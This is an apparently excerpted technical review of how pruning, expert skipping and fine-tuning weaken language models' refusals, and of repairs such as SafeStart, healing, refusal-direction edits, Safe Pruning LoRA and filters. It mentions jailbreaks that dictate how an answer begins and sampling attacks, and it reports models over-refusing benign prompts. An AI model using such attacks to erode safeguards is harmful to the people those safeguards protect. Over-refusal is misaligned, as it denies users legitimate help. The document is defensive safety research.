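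Potraghloo and colleagues then fixed every setting and tried 889 new requests. Skipping experts raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 points, and SafeStart reduced the rise to between 0.6 and 2.6 points. SafeStart works less well against jailbreaks that dictate how the answer begins. Under one such jailbreak, Ling-lite's rate of harmful answers rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart, compared with 6.8 points when the model skipped experts throughout. SafeStart can't help after expert pruning, because the experts it would run at the start have been deleted.

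### Healing and the choice of examples

Healing can restore refusals as well as abilities. Dhoka and colleagues healed their four small models on examples of structured output, function calls, instructions, maths, safety and general requests. The unpruned version of each model generated the answers, so the pruned version learned to copy the original, including any tendency to refuse harmless requests.

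The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refused many safe prompts before pruning. The refusal rates for unsafe prompts under the equal mixes and the damage-based mix are calculated from the published average scores. The 5% share is estimated from the published damage figures.

| Version of Qwen | Safety examples, share of training | Unsafe prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
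| Original | – | 97% | 51% | 1.9 |
| Equal mix, 1 million tokens | 17% | 99% | 59% | 2.1 |
| Equal mix, 4.48 million tokens | 17% | 98% | 52% | 2.0 |
| Mix based on damage, 1 million tokens | about 5% | 68% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Planned mix, 1 million tokens | None | 50% | 6% | 1.6 |

After healing (retraining after pruning) on equal shares of each kind of example, the model refused too many benign prompts, as the original had. A program chose the other mix by predicting which examples would raise the scores most, and that mix happened to contain no safety examples. The model healed on it refused only half of the unsafe prompts but answered nearly all the benign ones. The average of these two rates was almost the same for both mixes, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the change.

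All four healed versions separated unsafe prompts from benign ones far better than the unhealed pruned Qwen, which had a d′ of about 0.5. Even training without safety examples restored most of this ability. The safety examples seem mainly to have determined how readily the model refused. However, the training mixes also differed in their other examples, so a controlled test would change only the number of safety examples. The highest d′ values are also imprecise because there were only 100 prompts of each kind.

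The mix also affected SmolLM2, which refused 75% of unsafe and 21% of benign prompts after healing on equal shares, but 43% of unsafe and 8% of benign prompts after healing on a planned mix. A developer who wants to keep refusals without copying the original model's excess caution could try removing its refusals of harmless requests from the training examples, though Dhoka and colleagues did not test this.

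Refusals returned more easily than some other abilities. After training on one million tokens of the equal mix, the four models had regained 96% to 104% of their original safety scores, but only 15% to 38% of their original maths scores. Training on 4.48 million tokens raised the maths figure to between 29% and 58%. Most of the training for Llama and Qwen ran on laptops with 8 GB GPUs.

Repair after fine-tuning may need even less data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" also reduced compliance with harmful requests, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. This suggests that the model could still refuse once it had started to, although a product can't begin every answer with an apology. Pruning deletes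 weights that fine-tuning leaves in place, so 50 examples may not be enough to repair a pruned model.

### Strengthening the refusal direction

A developer can also edit the weights directly, without training. Chhabra and Khalili take the refusal direction r from the original model and use it to change two grids of weights in one layer of the pruned model:

W′ = W + α · r rᵀ W

For an input x, rᵀWx measures how far the layer's output points along the refusal direction r. The edit adds r to that output in proportion to rᵀWx, with α setting the strength. This amplifies whatever refusal signal the layer still produces, so it can do little if pruning has destroyed the signal.

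The repair helped one version of Llama-2 substantially but did less for the most damaged version, which had its smallest weights removed. In that version, the repair cut failures to refuse plain requests from 60% to about 48%. When an attacker changed how the software picked tokens, the model did slightly worse than it had before the repair. In the version of Llama-3 pruned on examples of refusals, the repair made no difference against adversarial text.

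Finding the direction took 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests. The edit makes deleted weights non-zero again, but the two grids hold only about 1% of the weights in Llama-2-7B. Scores on ordinary tests changed by between −2.0 and +1.5 points. Those tests do not measure whether the model began refusing harmless requests, which is a risk of amplifying a refusal signal.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, address that risk by limiting the edit:

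W′ = W + α · r rᵀ Π W

The added term Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that lies in the directions the layer uses most on harmful requests. This should push the model strongly towards refusal on harmful requests and hardly at all on harmless ones.

The edit was tested on fine-tuned models that had not been pruned. Before the edit, a version of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned on finance complied with 21% of plain harmful requests and 72% of harmful requests about finance. Afterward, these rates were 0% and 7%. For a finance version of Llama-2, compliance with harmful finance requests fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%.

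False refusals rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points across five models, while a simpler method that always adds the refusal direction raised them by 94 points. However, Chhabra and colleagues measured this on everyday instructions, and harmless requests that sound harmful would be a harder test. The Gemma finance model also lost 5 points on a reading test and 3.5 on another test of language understanding.

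### Removing harmful changes after specialisation

A company that fine-tunes a pruned model for its own field may weaken refusals again. If the fine-tuning added weights beside the original ones, the company could delete the harmful additions with Ao and colleagues' Safe Pruning LoRA.

For each layer, the method subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the chat model. The difference, M, represents what the layer learned in becoming a safe assistant. The method then measures how much of the fine-tuning change, Δ, lies outside the directions in M:

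distance = ‖Δ − PΔ‖, where P = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ

Ao and colleagues project the change that fine-tuning made to each layer onto the directions in which safety training moved that layer, then measure the distance between the change and its projection. A large distance means that fine-tuning moved the layer in ways the safety training did not. They rank the layers by a rescaled version of this distance and delete the weights that fine-tuning added to the ten highest-scoring layers. The method needs no further training or data, but it does need both the base and chat versions of the model.

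The method worked even when the training data included harmful examples. After training on 1,000 everyday instructions and 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B Chat failed to refuse 81% of harmful requests. Deleting the extra weights in ten layers reduced its failure rate to 7%, and Gemma-7B's from 85% to 14%. The models' answers matched reference answers about as well as before. In a Llama-2 model trained to summarise conversations, deleting the extra weights in 20 layers instead of ten slightly worsened both summaries and refusals.

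Ao and colleagues also report that the method made the model answer about 12.5% faster. That figure is hard to interpret because they compare it with the original model before fine-tuning. Deleting some of the weights that fine-tuning added should not make a model faster than one that never had them.

The researchers searched answers for refusal phrases but did not test harmless requests that sound harmful, so the treated models might also refuse more of those. They also did not start from a pruned model. A company could probably apply the method to one if it made the same cuts in the base and chat versions, so that their weights could still be compared.

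### Filters beside the model

An outside filter doesn't depend on what pruning did to the model. Meta's Llama Guard, introduced in 2023, is an early example, and Meta later pruned a small version for use on phones. OpenAI's more recent gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about a request before classifying it.

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard would take at least 11 GB at the 4.25 bits per weight that OpenAI uses for the model's experts. That is less than 3% of the 394 GB that the half-size Qwen3-Coder leaves free on an eight-GPU server. But a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B takes only 5.4 GB, so adding the same filter would roughly triple the memory needed for weights. Adding an 8-billion-weight version of Llama Guard instead would still double it.

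The delay a filter adds depends on what it checks and how. It can check a request while the main model starts on its answer, but to check the answer, the operator has to hold text back until the filter has read it. A filter that reasons before deciding adds more delay. At 50 tokens per second, 200 tokens of reasoning would add four seconds.

Some defences require processing each request several times. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe one that deletes different parts of a request and checks each shortened version, and another that sends several altered copies of the request to the main model and takes a majority vote. With ten copies, the main model would need about ten times as much computation, which could cancel much of the savings from pruning.

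Filters also make mistakes. When Potraghloo and colleagues used the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard 3 to grade answers, it labelled as harmful 89% to 97% of those that people had judged only partly compliant. That strictness is useful in a filter meant to stop any harmful help, but it may also block acceptable answers. If a harmful request gets past the filter, only the pruned model's own refusals can stop it.

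### Cost and model size

The table compares the cost of the remedies that change the model or how it runs. Changes in ordinary scores are in percentage points.

| Remedy | Extra work | Change in ordinary scores | Largest model tested | Tested on pruned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading refusals out | Fine-tuning on up to 2,000 examples | −3.7 to +3.0, with larger gains in truthfulness | 8 billion weights | Only under attack |
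| Protecting channels | A short probe for each batch | Not reported | 14 billion | Yes |
| SafeStart | All usual experts at the start of each answer | Maths within 1.4 of the original | 17 billion | No, experts only skipped |
| Healing | 1 million training tokens | Large gains over the pruned model | 1.7 billion | Yes |
| Strengthening the refusal direction | 320 requests, no training | −2.0 to +1.5 | 8 billion | Yes |
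| Limited version of the same edit | Stored activity on harmful requests, no training | −5.0 to +3.5 | 9 billion | No |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | No training or data | −0.2 to +2.5 in overlap with reference answers | 8 billion | No |

These models are about the size that companies run on phones, laptops and single GPUs. None of the teams tried its remedy on a model with hundreds of billions of weights, where expert pruning saves the most memory.

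Memory is probably a bigger obstacle to healing such a model than computation. Training Qwen3-Coder on one million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly three times as many as using the same tokens for calibration. The half-size version needs 246 GB for its weights alone, and training also requires storing intermediate results and the changes to the weights. If the company used the unpruned model to generate the training answers, as Dhoka and colleagues did, it would need that model as well.

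*RAZOR* recommends an independent safety evaluation before deployment. Testing the repaired model adds little to the cost. Potraghloo and colleagues report that generating and grading answers to 1,416 requests takes minutes on a single workstation GPU, at least for models of the size they tested.
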